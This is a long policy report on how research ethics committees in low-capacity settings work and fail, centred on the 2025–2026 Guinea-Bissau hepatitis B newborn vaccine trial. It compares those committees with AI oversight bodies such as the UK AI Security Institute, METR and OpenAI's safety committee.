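# What research ethics committees in low-capacity settings teach about overseeing AI

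## What does a research ethics committee do, and which AI bodies resemble it?

A research ethics committee is a group of people who must approve a study on human beings before it starts. Americans call it an institutional review board, or IRB. Most members are usually doctors and scientists, joined by a lawyer or an ethicist and one or two people with no background in research. They read the protocol, the written plan of the study, and decide whether the researchers may go ahead. *The Structure and Function of Research Ethics Committees in Africa* (Kass, Hyder and colleagues, 2007) explains that the committee serves as a third party that reviews the risks, the benefits and how researchers ask for consent, and protects vulnerable people from exploitation.

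Review of this kind became a condition of research after researchers had abused their subjects. Nazi doctors experimented on concentration-camp prisoners. In the Tuskegee study, which ran from 1932 to 1972, the US Public Health Service left hundreds of Black men with syphilis untreated to watch the disease progress. *Content development footprints for the establishment of a National Bioethics Committee* includes both cases in the history behind the international codes. The best known of those codes is the Declaration of Helsinki, which the World Medical Association adopted in 1964. Since 1975 it has called for an independent committee to consider each protocol. But the declaration is not law, and Motari, Ota and Kirigia noted in *Readiness of ethics review systems for a changing public health landscape* that most African countries cannot enforce such guidelines until they write them into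 their own rules.

American research money comes with firmer terms. The Common Rule, a set of regulations that 15 US federal departments and agencies share, dates from 1991. It covers research that the government conducts or supports at home and abroad, according to eCFR's *Protection of Human Subjects* (2018). A foreign hospital or university that takes part must give a written promise, called an assurance, to follow the rules, and must normally certify that a committee has approved the study. A US department can accept the foreign country's own procedures instead, but only if it finds them at least as protective. The US Department of Health and Human Services explains that its approval of an assurance means it has received the required documents, not that it has determined that the institution complies. A hospital can therefore hold a valid assurance while its committee barely functions.

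A study's sponsor is the company, government or foundation that pays for it, and its host country is where it takes place. Sponsors from rich countries have moved many trials to poorer ones. *Composition and capacity of Institutional Review Boards, and challenges experienced by members* (Seralegne, Wangamati and colleagues, 2022) lists lower costs, lighter regulation and patients who have never had treatment among the attractions. The committees that review these trials often work in low-capacity settings, meaning places where the overseer lacks the money, staff, expertise or legal power its task requires. Poverty is the most common reason, but a well-funded office in a rich country also fits the definition if its task requires more than it has.

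### One protocol, from submission to suspension

Suppose a US government agency pays for a trial of a new malaria drug, and a university hospital in the host country runs it. The World Health Organization (WHO 2023) describes good practice for ethics review in a tool that countries can use to rate their own committees. HHS's *Unofficial Amended Revised Common Rule Regulatory Text* (2018) gives the legal minimum for a trial with this sponsor.

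The lead researcher submits the protocol with the consent form and supporting papers, and in many places pays a fee. The committee's staff check that nothing is missing and sort the application by risk. Some low-risk studies are exempt. Others qualify for expedited review, in which the chair or an experienced member decides without a meeting. Under the US rules, this reviewer may approve a study, but only the full committee may reject one. Our drug trial carries more than minimal risk, so it goes to the full committee. In Ethiopia it would also go to the national committee, which reviews clinical trials and other sensitive studies.

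Members then read the papers, though the number who read them closely varies by committee. Seralegne and colleagues interviewed members of four committees in Addis Ababa, each with 9 to 18 members. In three of the four, two reviewers examine an application and recommend a decision to the rest. In the fourth, the lead researcher briefly explains the study to the committee. If no member understands the genetics in a protocol, for example, the committee can invite an outside expert, who may join the discussion but not vote.

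Committees must decide whether the study's design keeps risks as low as it can, whether the remaining risks are reasonable given the likely benefits, whether the choice of participants is fair, and whether each participant will give informed consent. The US rules also tell committees not to consider the possible long-range effects of applying what the study discovers, for example on public policy. WHO's list is wider here, since it includes the effect of the research on the communities where it takes place.

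A committee needs a quorum to make a decision at a full meeting. WHO asks for at least half the members, including one layperson and one person from outside the institution. The US rules require a majority of members, including one whose main concerns are not scientific. The committee must have an outside member but can meet without that person. Approval takes a majority of those present. The smallest legal committee has five members, so three can form a quorum and two can approve a trial. Members with a conflict of interest in the study cannot take part in the review, except to supply information.

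The committee can approve the protocol, require changes or reject it. Under the US rules, it gives written reasons for a rejection and lets the researcher reply. More important for the comparison with AI, the hospital's officials may not approve a study that the committee has not approved, though they may turn down one that it has. WHO wants national laws to go a little further, so that nobody can overrule a rejection unless a court or regulator finds that the committee abused its authority.

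After approving the drug trial, the committee continues to oversee it, which is called post-approval monitoring. It reviews the trial at least once a year, or more often if the risks warrant it, until only data analysis or routine clinical follow-up remains. Between reviews, the researchers must report unexpected harms promptly. They must also get approval for any change to the protocol, unless the change is needed to remove an immediate danger to participants. The committee may send someone to observe the trial or the consent interviews. It can suspend or end its approval if the researchers depart from its requirements or participants suffer unexpected serious harm.

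### Who appoints the members, and who pays

Most of this work falls to institutional committees, each belonging to a single hospital, university or research institute. The institution typically chooses the members. In the United States, HHS's *Federalwide Assurance (FWA) for the Protection of Human Subjects* also requires it to ensure that the committee has meeting space and enough staff. The members therefore judge studies that bring money and prestige to the institution that appointed them. WHO's remedies for this conflict of interest are fixed and staggered terms, no early removal except for a substantial breach of duty, and funding that gives nobody a financial reason to approve or reject a particular study.

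A national ethics committee reviews studies for a whole country or supervises its institutional committees. A national bioethics committee advises the government on policy for ethical questions in medicine and science, such as organ transplantation or genome editing. A committee's name does not reliably show which kind it is. *Taking stock of the availability and functions of National Ethics Committees worldwide* (Hummel, Adam and colleagues, 2021) sorted 124 national bodies by what they did: 50 had a general bioethics role, 41 mainly reviewed protocols, 12 wrote research policy, 16 combined functions, and 5 had websites that did not make their role clear. In low-income countries, 10 of 13 bodies focused on research, while half of those in high-income countries had the general bioethics role.

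According to a survey that Motari and colleagues carried out in 2012, Kenya's national ethics committee reviewed no research protocols. It advised the health ministry, settled disputes and accredited the institutional committees that did review protocols. Drug trials also go through a separate channel, the drug regulator. In the scheme set out in the Pan American Health Organization's *Oversight of research* (2024), the regulator deals directly with the sponsor, while a national body oversees ethics indirectly, through the committees it accredits.

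Governments usually appoint the members of national ethics committees. *A survey of national ethics and bioethics committees* (Köhler, Reis and Saxena, 2020) reports responses from 87 national bodies in 84 countries. The government appointed the members of 61 and funded 56. Of the 74 that named their sources of money, only one mentioned industry, but 26 mentioned fees for reviewing protocols, so part of their income came from the people whose studies they judged.

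### Four kinds of AI oversight body

In most countries a company can release an AI model without outside approval. This is the largest difference from medical research, where a study generally cannot start until a committee approves it. Many bodies do check AI systems or their developers, however, and they fall roughly into four kinds with very different powers.

Countries that import AI systems rely on a regulator or a ministry, such as Indonesia's Ministry of Communication and Digital Affairs. In January 2026 the ministry temporarily blocked Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, after people had used it to make sexualised fake images of real women and children. The ministry could stop the system within Indonesia, but it could not control how the American company trained or tested the model. Like a research ethics committee, it had the power to suspend, but it had never had the chance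 to approve the system before people used it.

Government testing institutes have more expertise than research ethics committees but less authority. The UK's AI Security Institute, part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, tests models from the companies that build the most capable ones. It has examined some models before release, under voluntary agreements with the developers. It can report its findings to the developer and to ministers, but it cannot forbid a release.

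An independent evaluator is an outside organisation that tests models or examines a developer's safety claims. METR, a non-profit in California, measures how well AI systems carry out long tasks on their own. It has no legal powers and needs the developer's cooperation to see anything that isn't public. It can publish an unfavourable finding, which may embarrass a company into changing its plans, but the decision remains the company's. Both METR and the British institute resemble an outside expert invited to a committee meeting, who can inform the decision but has no vote.

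The AI body that most closely resembles the institutional committee is a developer's own board. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, made up of directors of the non-profit foundation that controls the company, can hold back a model until the company has dealt with the committee's safety concerns. Like a hospital's committee, it is part of the organisation it oversees and can block work before it starts. A hospital director who lets a US-funded trial go ahead without the committee's approval breaks a federal regulation, whereas the power of OpenAI's committee comes from the company's own governance and from undertakings that OpenAI gave to the attorneys general of Delaware and California when it restructured in 2025. No general law requires other developers to have such a committee.

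### When a lesson carries over

An AI body's resemblance to a research ethics committee is weak evidence that the same lessons apply to it. Similarly organised bodies can fail for unrelated reasons, and a remedy that worked for one may not help the other. Throughout this report, a lesson about a failure therefore carries over to an AI body only if the cause of the committee's failure is also present there. A lesson about a remedy carries over only if the AI body shares the condition that made the remedy work.

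Ethics committees can be short of time. A member in Addis Ababa told Seralegne and colleagues that review was not a full-time job and came on top of other duties. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee could plausibly be short of time for the same reason, since its chair, Zico Kolter, is also a professor at Carnegie Mellon University. That is a good reason to ask how many hours members have for each review, though it does not prove that they hurry. Competing duties are mostly not a problem at the UK's AI Security Institute, whose staff test models full-time. The institute lacks the power to stop a release, and freeing its staff from other duties would not change that.

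## What happened when a US-funded vaccine trial came before Guinea-Bissau's ethics committee?

On 5 November 2025, Guinea-Bissau's national ethics committee approved a trial of hepatitis B vaccine in about 14,000 newborn babies. The government suspended the trial in January 2026, the committee approved a revised version in July, and the researchers abandoned it in October without having enrolled any babies. In between, two governments, a Danish university and two international health agencies argued over whether the committee had done its job and who had final authority.

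### The trial and its money

Guinea-Bissau, in West Africa, has 2.2 million people and is one of the poorest countries in the world. Most news reports say nearly one in five adults there is infected with hepatitis B, a virus that attacks the liver, while WHO's estimate for 2022 was a little over 12%. Mothers can infect their babies during birth. About 90% of babies exposed this way develop a chronic infection, and 15% to 25% of those eventually die of it, according to *CDC-funded hep B vaccine study in Africa suspended pending review, officials say*, from the news service of CIDRAP, a research centre at the University of Minnesota. WHO therefore recommends a first dose of vaccine within 24 hours of birth. Guinea-Bissau gives doses at six, 10 and 14 weeks, and planned to add the birth dose by 2028.

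The Bandim Health Project, a research centre in the capital, saw the delay as an opportunity for a trial. The project has worked in the country since 1978 and belongs to the University of Southern Denmark. Its leaders, the married couple Peter Aaby and Christine Stabell Benn, study what they call the non-specific effects of vaccines, meaning health effects beyond the targeted disease. They wanted to give all the babies the usual tuberculosis and polio vaccines at birth, and half of them hepatitis B vaccine as well. Every baby would then receive the routine hepatitis B doses from six weeks. The main outcome was death from any cause, or a first hospital admission for infection, within 42 days. The researchers also planned to look for eczema by age two and problems with brain development by age five.

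In December 2025 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) awarded the university $1.6 million over five years. Devex's *Guinea-Bissau still debating controversial US hepatitis B vaccine trial* noted that there was no competition for the grant. The CDC answers to Robert F. Kennedy Jr., the health secretary and a long-standing vaccine sceptic. On 5 December advisers Kennedy had picked voted to end the US recommendation that all newborns get the hepatitis B vaccine. News of the grant came less than two weeks later. Critics suspected that Kennedy's department had chosen researchers likely to find harm. The researchers replied, in Bandim Health Project's *Hepatitis B Birth-Dose Trial in Guinea-Bissau*, that they had conceived the study before the US policy changes and that funders had no part in its design, analysis or publication.

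### An approval, a coup and a suspension

When the CDC made its award, the only ethics approval the researchers could cite was from Bissau. They explained that Danish committees do not review studies that take place entirely abroad. In *‘It’s the sovereignty of the country’* (2026), Melody Schreiber, reporting for the Guardian, found no sign that they had gone to an American or Danish committee, although the Declaration of Helsinki calls for review in both the sponsor's country and the host country. She also counted six members on the Guinean committee, so six people were responsible for the entire ethics review of a trial with 14,000 infants. The researchers then updated the protocol, and by late January the committee had not approved the changes.

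Soldiers overthrew the government on 26 November, three weeks after the approval. Three days later the new rulers appointed as health minister a military doctor, Quinhin Nantote, who had taken no part in earlier discussions of the trial. Meanwhile, the US government had published a notice of the grant and CIDRAP had reported it. Doctors and ethicists in several countries began to compare the plan with Tuskegee.

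In mid-January it was unclear outside Bissau whether the trial would go ahead. The Africa Centres for Disease Control and Prevention (Africa CDC), the African Union's health agency, said it had been cancelled. The US health department said it would go ahead, and one of its officials called the African agency "a powerless, fake organization". On 22 January Nantote told a press briefing that he had decided "to suspend or even cancel" the study, and a US official contradicted him the same day. That Friday the department conceded that the trial was on pause, according to *A vaccine trial is called 'unethical' and a 'unique' opportunity* (2026), an NPR report published by WYSU.

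### Did the committee meet?

Nantote gave more than one account of what the committee had done. *‘Suspended or Cancelled’* (Cullinan, 2026) reports that he first told the briefing the committee had not yet met about the trial, and later that it "did not have the required technical resources" to approve one. These are different complaints, since a committee can meet and still lack those resources. Schreiber quotes him as saying, more cautiously, "We think that they did not meet". He was speaking through an interpreter and had not witnessed the events, which took place before his appointment. His director-general of public health, Armando Sifna, said there had been no meeting "for the approval at the level of the country", which could mean a meeting of the government rather than of the committee.

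But the researchers published an approval number, and a man who identified himself to Schreiber as the committee's interim director confirmed that it had approved the study. He also said the study had not mentioned that infants would go unvaccinated. If he meant the missing birth dose, the committee may have approved the trial without understanding the feature that WHO would later condemn. He may equally have meant that every child would eventually get the vaccine, which was true.

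Weaker evidence offers a possible way to reconcile these accounts. *Controversial Guinea-Bissau Vaccine Trial Suspended Amid Global Ethics Concerns*, a British local news summary that credits the BMJ, reports that the committee had four active members at the time of approval but needed six. It adds that the committee had kept using the signature of a president who had resigned long before. If that is right, the approval document could be genuine even if no valid meeting took place, and neither the minister nor the interim director need be lying. Four out of six would meet WHO's general standard of at least half the members, but apparently not the committee's own rule. Minutes or an attendance list would settle the matter, but none of these accounts cites either.

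### Would any child have been worse off?

The researchers defended the trial by saying that no child in it would receive fewer vaccines than national policy provided, and half would receive one more. In Bandim Health Project's *Response to WHO Statement* (2026), they pointed out that fewer newborns would therefore be exposed to infection from their mothers than without the trial. Their staff would also vaccinate on weekends and holidays, so more babies would get the tuberculosis and polio vaccines on time.

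The researchers also argued that the vaccine's overall effect on health was uncertain. Bandim Health Project's *A Statement on Ethical Questions* accepted that it prevents hepatitis B, but said no randomised trial had tested its overall effect when babies receive it at birth alongside the other two vaccines. Random assignment is usually thought fair when experts honestly disagree about which option is better, a condition known as clinical equipoise. The researchers saw such disagreement among their critics, some of whom accused them of depriving babies of a vital vaccine and others of exposing babies to a harmful one. They wrote that the two charges could not both be true, so the evidence must be lacking.

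WHO rejected this reasoning in a statement of 13 February. It said that researchers may withhold a proven treatment only when that is necessary to answer a critical safety question, and that there was too little credible evidence of a safety problem here. Christine Grady, former head of bioethics at the US National Institutes of Health's clinical centre, told NPR that a study must answer a valuable question to be ethical, and that this vaccine has long been known to be safe and effective.

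Much of the disagreement was about what to compare the trial with. The researchers' claim was correct when the trial was compared with what Guinea-Bissau's babies were already getting, but the critics compared it with what the researchers could have given those babies. Guinea-Bissau delayed the vaccine because it did not have enough doses, according to Al Jazeera's *Why US-funded vaccine trial plan for babies in Guinea-Bissau caused outrage*, not because its doctors doubted the vaccine. A team that had $1.6 million and could supply 7,000 birth doses could probably have supplied 14,000. Abdulhammad Babatunde, a doctor and researcher in Nigeria, told Schreiber that funders should spend their money on promoting the vaccine.

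Vaccinating everybody would have left no comparison group, so the case for the trial depended on how serious the doubt about safety was. Earlier studies in Guinea-Bissau and The Gambia had raised the possibility of a link between the vaccine and higher mortality. But outside statisticians led by Henrik Støvring of Aarhus University had just reviewed Bandim's randomised trials and concluded that the team had "systematically over-interpreted" them. Bandim disputed the review and asked the journal to retract it. The argument that the accusations contradict each other is also weak, because they did not have equal evidence behind them. The vaccine's benefit was established, while the harm was a hypothesis, mostly the researchers' own.

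The choice of outcomes made things worse, because the main measurement stopped at 42 days and liver disease from hepatitis B takes years or decades to appear. The trial could have detected early harm from the vaccine but not the deaths the vaccine is meant to prevent. The researchers could answer that nobody needed a new trial to show that benefit. Even so, a country deciding on the birth dose would have had to weigh any early harm against the later benefit, and the families in the unvaccinated group would have borne the risk.

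### The university's hold and the alleged conflict of interest

Guinea-Bissau's foreign minister, João Bernardo Vieira, told Reuters after the suspension that the trial was "not going to happen, period". The University of Southern Denmark then placed it on "full hold", which the British summary dates to March. CIDRAP's *Danish university places hold on controversial hepatitis B vaccine study in Guinea-Bissau* reports that the university's dean of health sciences, Ole Skøtt, said there might be conflicts of interest in the Bissau committee's approval and asked WHO's own research ethics committee to look at the protocol. He did not say who had the conflict or what it was, and no public account has identified it.

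The committee and the project it was judging seem to have shared a parent organisation, either Guinea-Bissau's health ministry or the national public health institute, INASA. Bandim Health Project describes itself as a collaboration between the Danish university and the ministry, and it formally sits under INASA. The committee's approval numbers include the letters INASA, and Magda Robalo, a former health minister, described the committee to Al Jazeera as a small body within the ministry. The shared parent is an inference from names and organisation charts, and Skøtt may have meant something else, such as a member who worked with the researchers.

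Robalo also complained that the public health institute had not known about the study, which she thought was large enough to need the institute's approval. That is odd if Bandim is formally part of the institute, but it could have happened if the researchers dealt directly with the committee and nobody passed the protocol up.

### What the revised protocol changed

The committee approved a revised protocol on 14 July 2026. The protocol, Bandim Health Project's *The effects of hepatitis B vaccination at birth on all-cause early-life morbidity* (2026), adds hepatitis B and HIV tests for the mothers and a placebo for the comparison group.

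The researchers had earlier argued against testing mothers. They worried that a positive result would create duties they could not meet, since an infected mother had no guarantee of antiviral drugs or long-term care and her older children might be infected too. They also feared that testing would hurt recruitment and leave the trial with too little statistical power. But without the tests, nobody would have known which of the babies without a birth dose had infected mothers. Finding and protecting those babies was the critics' most urgent demand.

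It only partly answered the objection. WHO recommends the birth dose for every baby, partly because children also catch the virus from people other than their mothers. The researchers themselves had argued that most infections in Guinea-Bissau do not pass from mother to child at birth. If they were right, a baby whose mother tested negative would still face some risk, though probably a much smaller one, during the six weeks before the first routine dose.

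The placebo is harder to explain. In February the researchers had said they left out a saline injection because the national committee did not permit it in newborns, and had offered to consider vitamin K instead. By July the committee had either relaxed its rule or accepted a different placebo. The scientific purpose of a placebo is to keep parents and hospital staff from knowing which babies had the vaccine, so that this knowledge cannot influence whether parents take a sick baby to hospital or whether doctors admit the baby.

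### Approval in Denmark, refusal in Bissau

The Danish university then had its own research ethics committee review the trial, but management kept the final decision because the executive board had ruled on 16 April that the committee's assessments were advisory. The committee gave a favourable assessment on 30 September, and a new dean, Jakob Grauslund, approved the study on 7 October. CIDRAP's *Hepatitis B vaccine study condemned as unethical wins approval from Danish university* reports that he cited both that assessment and the July approval in Bissau, and said the trial could not begin without authorisation from Guinea-Bissau's government.

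The outside opinion Skøtt had wanted seems never to have arrived. The university says WHO did not assess the ethics of the revised protocol, according to *Guinea-Bissau rejects US-funded hepatitis B vaccine trial* (2026), a report that News Made Clear compiled with AI from other outlets. WHO's published objections therefore concern the original design, and it is not known how far the changes would have satisfied its ethics reviewers. In the BBC's November report, WHO's representative in Bissau, Walter Kazadi Mulombo, still called it unethical to withhold the birth dose.

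News of the dean's approval surprised the government in Bissau. On 13 October Nantote said his ministry had not authorised the trial as reports described it, and that the January suspension still stood. Stabell Benn later told the news site Ars Technica that the Council of Ministers had confirmed the rejection on 16 October. On 19 October the judicial police searched Bandim's offices and seized a batch of hepatitis B vaccine meant for children. The police did not link the batch to the trial and said the seizure was not in itself a sign of a problem with the vaccine, according to EconoTimes' *Guinea-Bissau Police Seize Hepatitis B Vaccines at Bandim Project* (2026).

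Two days later Frederik Schaltz-Buchholzer, a lead researcher, announced that the study would not go ahead because it lacked government approval. The BBC and others reported the cancellation in early November, but there is no clear sign that the government made a new decision that month. The study ended when the researchers accepted a refusal from January. In the BBC report, reprinted by Graphic Online as *Why a US-funded vaccine trial on babies was cancelled in Guinea-Bissau* (2026), Mulombo said officials were considering bringing the birth dose forward to the first quarter of 2027. That would remove the comparison group on which the trial's design depended.

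### Four separate failures

The case involved several failures with different causes, although the minister more or less attributed them all to weak capacity. Fixing one failure would not have fixed the others.

The review itself was doubtful, and a shortage of tools was probably not the main reason. EDCTP's *Guinea-Bissau National Research Ethics Committee website launched* records that a capacity-building project had already given the committee a website and forms for evaluating protocols, developed with a regional ethics committee in Spain. If the report credited to the BMJ is accurate, the committee was short of members and had no properly appointed president, problems that evaluation forms could not fix. The second approval is harder to interpret, because by July critics around the world had explained their objections and the committee still said yes. The changes or the argument from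 national policy may have persuaded it, and a competent reviewer could accept that argument. It may also have been no freer to refuse than before.

The committee also had possible ties to the researchers. It shared a parent institution with the project, which had been part of the country's health research for nearly fifty years, so even a full committee of experts with a week to meet could have been reluctant to reject the project. No one has shown that this influenced either vote. The suspicion still did damage, because Skøtt gave it as a reason for his hold and for seeking another opinion.

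The parties had also not agreed who had the final say. Africa CDC's checklist for trials requires written authorisation from the national drug regulator, approval from the ethics committee and explicit clearance from the government. The researchers acknowledged in January that ethics and regulatory steps remained, yet the US health department was announcing that the trial would proceed. Robalo thought that the public health institute should have decided. A ministry can properly stop a trial that a committee has approved, as hospital officials can under the American rules. But the parties had not settled beforehand whose permission was still missing, so each new approval looked to somebody like the go-ahead.

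The trial stopped because of politics and publicity. Vieira attributed the halt to criticism from researchers and members of the US Congress, according to CIDRAP's *Guinea-Bissau officials stop CDC-funded hepatitis B vaccine trial*. Mulombo said WHO became concerned when people asked about the study and it could find no public protocol. Much of the detail reached the public through leaks, including a January version of the protocol that a former CDC employee passed to the newsletter Inside Medicine. The coup may have helped stop the trial by installing a minister who had no earlier decision to defend. Pressure could as easily have kept the trial going. Babatunde warned that officials in such a poor country might hesitate to restrict an American study, depending on what they stood to lose.

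The trial was suspended in January, the month enrolment was due to begin. If the sponsor had been less notorious and there had been no public notice of the grant, the first babies might well have been enrolled before anyone outside Bissau asked to see the protocol.

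## Why do some committees approve without real review?

Guinea-Bissau's committee may have approved a trial in 14,000 babies without holding a valid meeting. If so, it was rubber-stamping, which means approving without a review that could have changed the outcome. A committee can also rubber-stamp at a full meeting, if its members haven't read the protocol, don't understand it, or leave the decision to the one colleague who does. Researchers get the same approval letter in every case, so nobody can tell from the letters how often this happens.

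Most of the evidence comes from asking committees about themselves. In 2004, Kass and colleagues e-mailed a questionnaire to African professionals who had trained in bioethics at Johns Hopkins University in the United States. Ten of them described 12 committees in nine countries. The busiest committee reviewed 600 protocols a year, while three reviewed between eight and 12. Seven committees met monthly. One had recently stopped meeting in person and left decisions to its chair or individual members. Some of the trainees said that a few committees tended to rubber-stamp studies to secure foreign money. This is the most direct testimony on the subject, but it is limited because Kass and colleagues neither count such approvals nor describe one.

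The sample probably makes African committees look better than they are. Each committee had a connection to someone who had recently completed intensive training, and two had been founded by a trainee only the year before. In five of the nine committees with written procedures, the trainee had written them after returning home.

In 2003, WHO asked the governments of all 46 countries in its African region whether they had a national research ethics committee. *Status of national research bioethics committees in the WHO African region* (Kirigia, Wambebe and Baba-Moussa, 2005) reports that of the 28 countries that replied, ten had no committee, including Guinea-Bissau. Eight of those ten had a substitute, usually a few colleagues whom the health ministry picked whenever a proposal arrived. Sixteen countries reported how often their committee had met in the past year. Seven said monthly, and one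 said never. The researchers later wished they had asked why, because a committee with nothing to review is in a very different position from one that cannot raise a quorum.

### Minutes per protocol

Suppose the committee with 600 protocols a year held 12 meetings of three hours each. It would have 3.6 minutes per protocol, which is too little time for a real review. If the members spent half an hour on each of the 30 hardest studies, they would have just over two minutes for each of the others.

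This sum is only an illustration. Low-risk studies may never reach a meeting, and the sum leaves out the work that members do at home. Many committees ask two members to read each protocol in advance, which also takes time. Committees in sub-Saharan Africa have about 11 members on average, according to *Composition, training needs and independence of ethics review committees across Africa* (Nyika, Kilama and colleagues, 2009). With two readers for each of 600 protocols, each member of an average committee would have to read about 109 a year, or two a week, on top of a job.

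Most committees are much less busy than this. In *Identifying structures, processes, resources and needs of research ethics committees in Egypt*, Sleem, El-Kamary and Silverman (2010) surveyed 12 of the 18 Egyptian committees they could find. Meetings lasted two hours on average and covered 3.8 protocols, which allows about half an hour for each. South African committees had less time per protocol. *Health Research Ethics Committees in South Africa 12 years into democracy* reports an average of 12 protocols per meeting, and 30 at the busiest committee, which would allow six minutes for each in a three-hour meeting.

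Workloads vary widely between committees. *COVID-19 and ethics in action* (Abdissa, Abay and colleagues, 2026) reports an online survey of 48 committee chairs and 50 members from 16 African countries, carried out between July and September 2021. More than half of the respondents were in East Africa. Of the 45 chairs who gave figures for 2019, 29 said their committees had reviewed fewer than 100 protocols, and these committees averaged about 36. Four committees averaged more than 600 and together handled 43% of all the protocols in the survey. So overload is rare among committees, but a large share of studies may still pass through an overloaded one. The total number of protocols rose by about 13% in 2020, and most members reported more amendments to studies they had already approved.

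Members are often unpaid, so it is harder to demand that they read protocols closely. Eight of the 12 committees in the 2004 survey paid their members nothing, and seven of the 12 in Egypt apparently didn't pay theirs either. A doctor who spends an afternoon reading protocols may lose patient fees, and if she skims the protocols instead, probably nobody will notice.

*Differences and structural weaknesses of institutional mechanisms for health research ethics* (Sambiéni, 2018) compares how four committees, in Burkina Faso, Gaza, Peru and the Democratic Republic of the Congo, reviewed the same study of unwanted pregnancy and abortion. Sambiéni's team submitted the study and also carried out 47 interviews, including 15 with committee members. All four committees approved the study, the quickest in a week or two and the slowest in two months. In every country, only some of the members examined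 the file. A Peruvian member said it was difficult, if not impossible, to bring everybody together, because they were volunteers with heavy workloads and conflicting schedules. Those who attended did not always have time to study the papers.

In Gaza, three of the ten members reviewed the file. Sambiéni suggests that a smaller group could handle studies with very low risks, but this study does not seem to qualify, since women in Gaza feared reprisals if anyone learned that they had ended a pregnancy. The committee also did not ask to see a consent form. Researchers often complain about ethics committees, so an applicant's account needs some caution, but Sambiéni got his approvals and so had no rejection to resent. He also noticed that committees that tried to work as a team took longer, while the fast ones often relied on one or a few people with particular authority. A quick answer can therefore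 come from an efficient office or from a chair who decides alone.

### Training and expertise

Extra time is little help to members who cannot tell what is wrong with a study. In Egypt, 73% of members had received some ethics training, but this could mean a half-day workshop. Seven of 11 Egyptian committees rated their capacity to review international studies as good or excellent, yet six of the 11 listed their members' competence as a problem. *Capacity mapping of national ethics committees in the Eastern Mediterranean Region* found that ten of 15 national committees reported a lack of training in medical ethics. *Situation analysis of research ethics governance in Pakistan* (Jafarey, Shekhani and colleagues, 2023) found that 14 of 18 committees required no training before a member joined, though some of those members will have had training anyway.

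The interviews that Seralegne and colleagues held in Addis Ababa in 2018 are more helpful than these figures for identifying which knowledge is missing, although they covered only ten people. All ten had attended courses on the fundamentals of research ethics, and nine called their training basic. They wanted to learn about clinical trials, genetic studies and traditional medicine. One member described reading how much blood a study would take and wondering what the risk was. A general course teaches that risks must be reasonable, but not how much blood a researcher can safely take from a malnourished child. Six of the ten said they turned to consultants for unfamiliar protocols, which works as long as members realise they need one.

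Members who lack expertise tend to defer to those who have it. About 70% of the Egyptian members were physicians, and in five committees more than 80% were. One of the Johns Hopkins trainees recalled that when his committee was new, the community members deferred to the scientists and the reviews dealt almost entirely with science. A member in Addis Ababa said that committees sometimes invited non-scientists to satisfy the rule on community representation, but that these members lacked the training to contribute much.

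Deference is often sensible, since a pharmacologist probably knows more about the right dose. It becomes a problem when the question is moral, such as whether a poor family should accept six extra hospital visits for a small chance of benefit. If the committee leaves that question to the pharmacologist, the decision goes to somebody who is likely to see it much as the researchers do.

Members also concentrate on the parts of a protocol that they can judge. Anyone can spot a confusing sentence in a consent form, but judging risk takes technical knowledge. Kass and colleagues cite American research in which committees focused mainly on consent documents and spent less time on risk, the selection of participants and whether consent was truly voluntary. Reviewing consent forms is still useful. *Ethical issues of informed consent in malaria research proposals*, a review of 112 proposals submitted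 to a Thai university's committee, found that about two-thirds of researchers needed to improve their explanations to participants. But a clear form does not make a trial safe, and a committee could have corrected every sentence of the hepatitis B trial's form without noticing the comparison group or the 42-day outcome, which drew the main objections.

Committee chairs seem to know that risk is the hard part of review. In the 2021 survey, 63% named risk as a challenge during the pandemic, 50% named informed consent, and 48% named scientific design.

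### What has improved since 2007

African committees are better organised than when Kass and colleagues published their survey. Two of the 12 committees in that survey had no standard operating procedures. In 2021, 49 of 50 members told Abdissa and colleagues that their committee had a procedure for initial review, and 42 said it used a standard form to assess the protocol and consent papers. Four-fifths said their committee met at least monthly. Guinea-Bissau had no national committee in 2003 but now has one.

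By 2010 Mozambique's national committee could no longer keep up with the protocols it received, so it let institutions set up committees for lower-risk studies and kept the final decision on clinical trials. *Research ethics review at University Eduardo Mondlane (UEM)/Maputo Central Hospital, Mozambique (2013–2016)* (Sacarlal, Muchanga and colleagues, 2018) describes one of the first of these institutional committees. When they join, its 15 members receive training in medical ethics and in how to evaluate a protocol. The committee handled 309 protocols in its first four years, or about seven a month.

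Some of the apparent progress may reflect which committees answered the surveys. Abdissa and colleagues sent 600 e-mails to committee chairs, and 400 bounced. A committee without a working address could not take part, and it is unlikely to be among the best run. Self-reports can also be wrong. Seven committees in Pakistan said they were accredited, although the country had no body that accredits committees.

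Committees with written procedures also don't always follow them. Kudaibergenova and Jain (2026), in *Decision Letters from a Kyrgyz Research Ethics Committee (2018–2022)*, examined the records of the country's longest-standing committee. Its rules required at least one lay member and a list of who was present at each decision. They found no sign of a lay member, and names were missing for 506 of the 991 places on its review panels. The committee had also fast-tracked some applications only because the applicants faced a funding deadline or had applied as the committee returned from its summer break.

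The improvement in members' judgement is harder to establish. In 2021, four-fifths of the African members said they still needed training in ethics review. This may be partly a good sign, since people who know a little about a subject are often more aware of what they don't know.

### Why approval rates are poor evidence

The Kyrgyz committee received 138 applications in five years and rejected none. In South Africa, the six committees with figures for 2002 rejected an average of 4.5% of applications. These rates cannot show that such committees would approve almost anything.

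A committee's approval rate alone doesn't show how well it catches flawed studies. Suppose a committee receives 200 protocols, ten of them seriously flawed. If it rejects four of the flawed ones and approves everything else, its approval rate is 98%. If it rejects nine of the ten, the rate is 95.5%, only slightly lower, although it has let through one flawed study instead of six. A committee that rejected nine protocols at random would also approve 95.5%, but would probably catch none of the flawed ones. One that sent all ten back and approved them after the researchers fixed them would approve 100% and let no flawed study through.

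Approval rates also vary by chance. Suppose that 5% of protocols are flawed in the long run and that a committee catches every one. In a typical year it would see about four to 16 flawed protocols among 200, so its approval rate could be anything from 92% to 98%. In a year with only four, this perfect committee would have the same approval rate as the one that missed six bad studies.

Having someone else read the same protocols to see what the committee missed gives better evidence of weak review than the absence of rejections does. Kudaibergenova and Jain did this for the Kyrgyz files. Many protocols did not explain how the researchers would anonymize data or who would have access to it, and information about funding was often missing. The committee frequently did not ask about these gaps. These omissions do not show that anyone was in danger, because about 70% of the studies were observational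 and only four were clinical trials. The conclusion that review was weak also rests on two readers' assessments.

### Requests for changes

Review may have most of its effect through the changes committees request. The Kyrgyz committee approved 76 applications (55%) as they stood, approved 59 with recommendations and sent three back for a better design. Its rate of approval without changes was higher than the published rates Kudaibergenova and Jain cite for Finland (4%), South Africa (24%), the United Kingdom (28%), France (31%) and Spain (38%). The comparison is rough, because the Kyrgyz secretary turned away incomplete applications before the committee counted them, and other countries may have counted such applications as needing changes.

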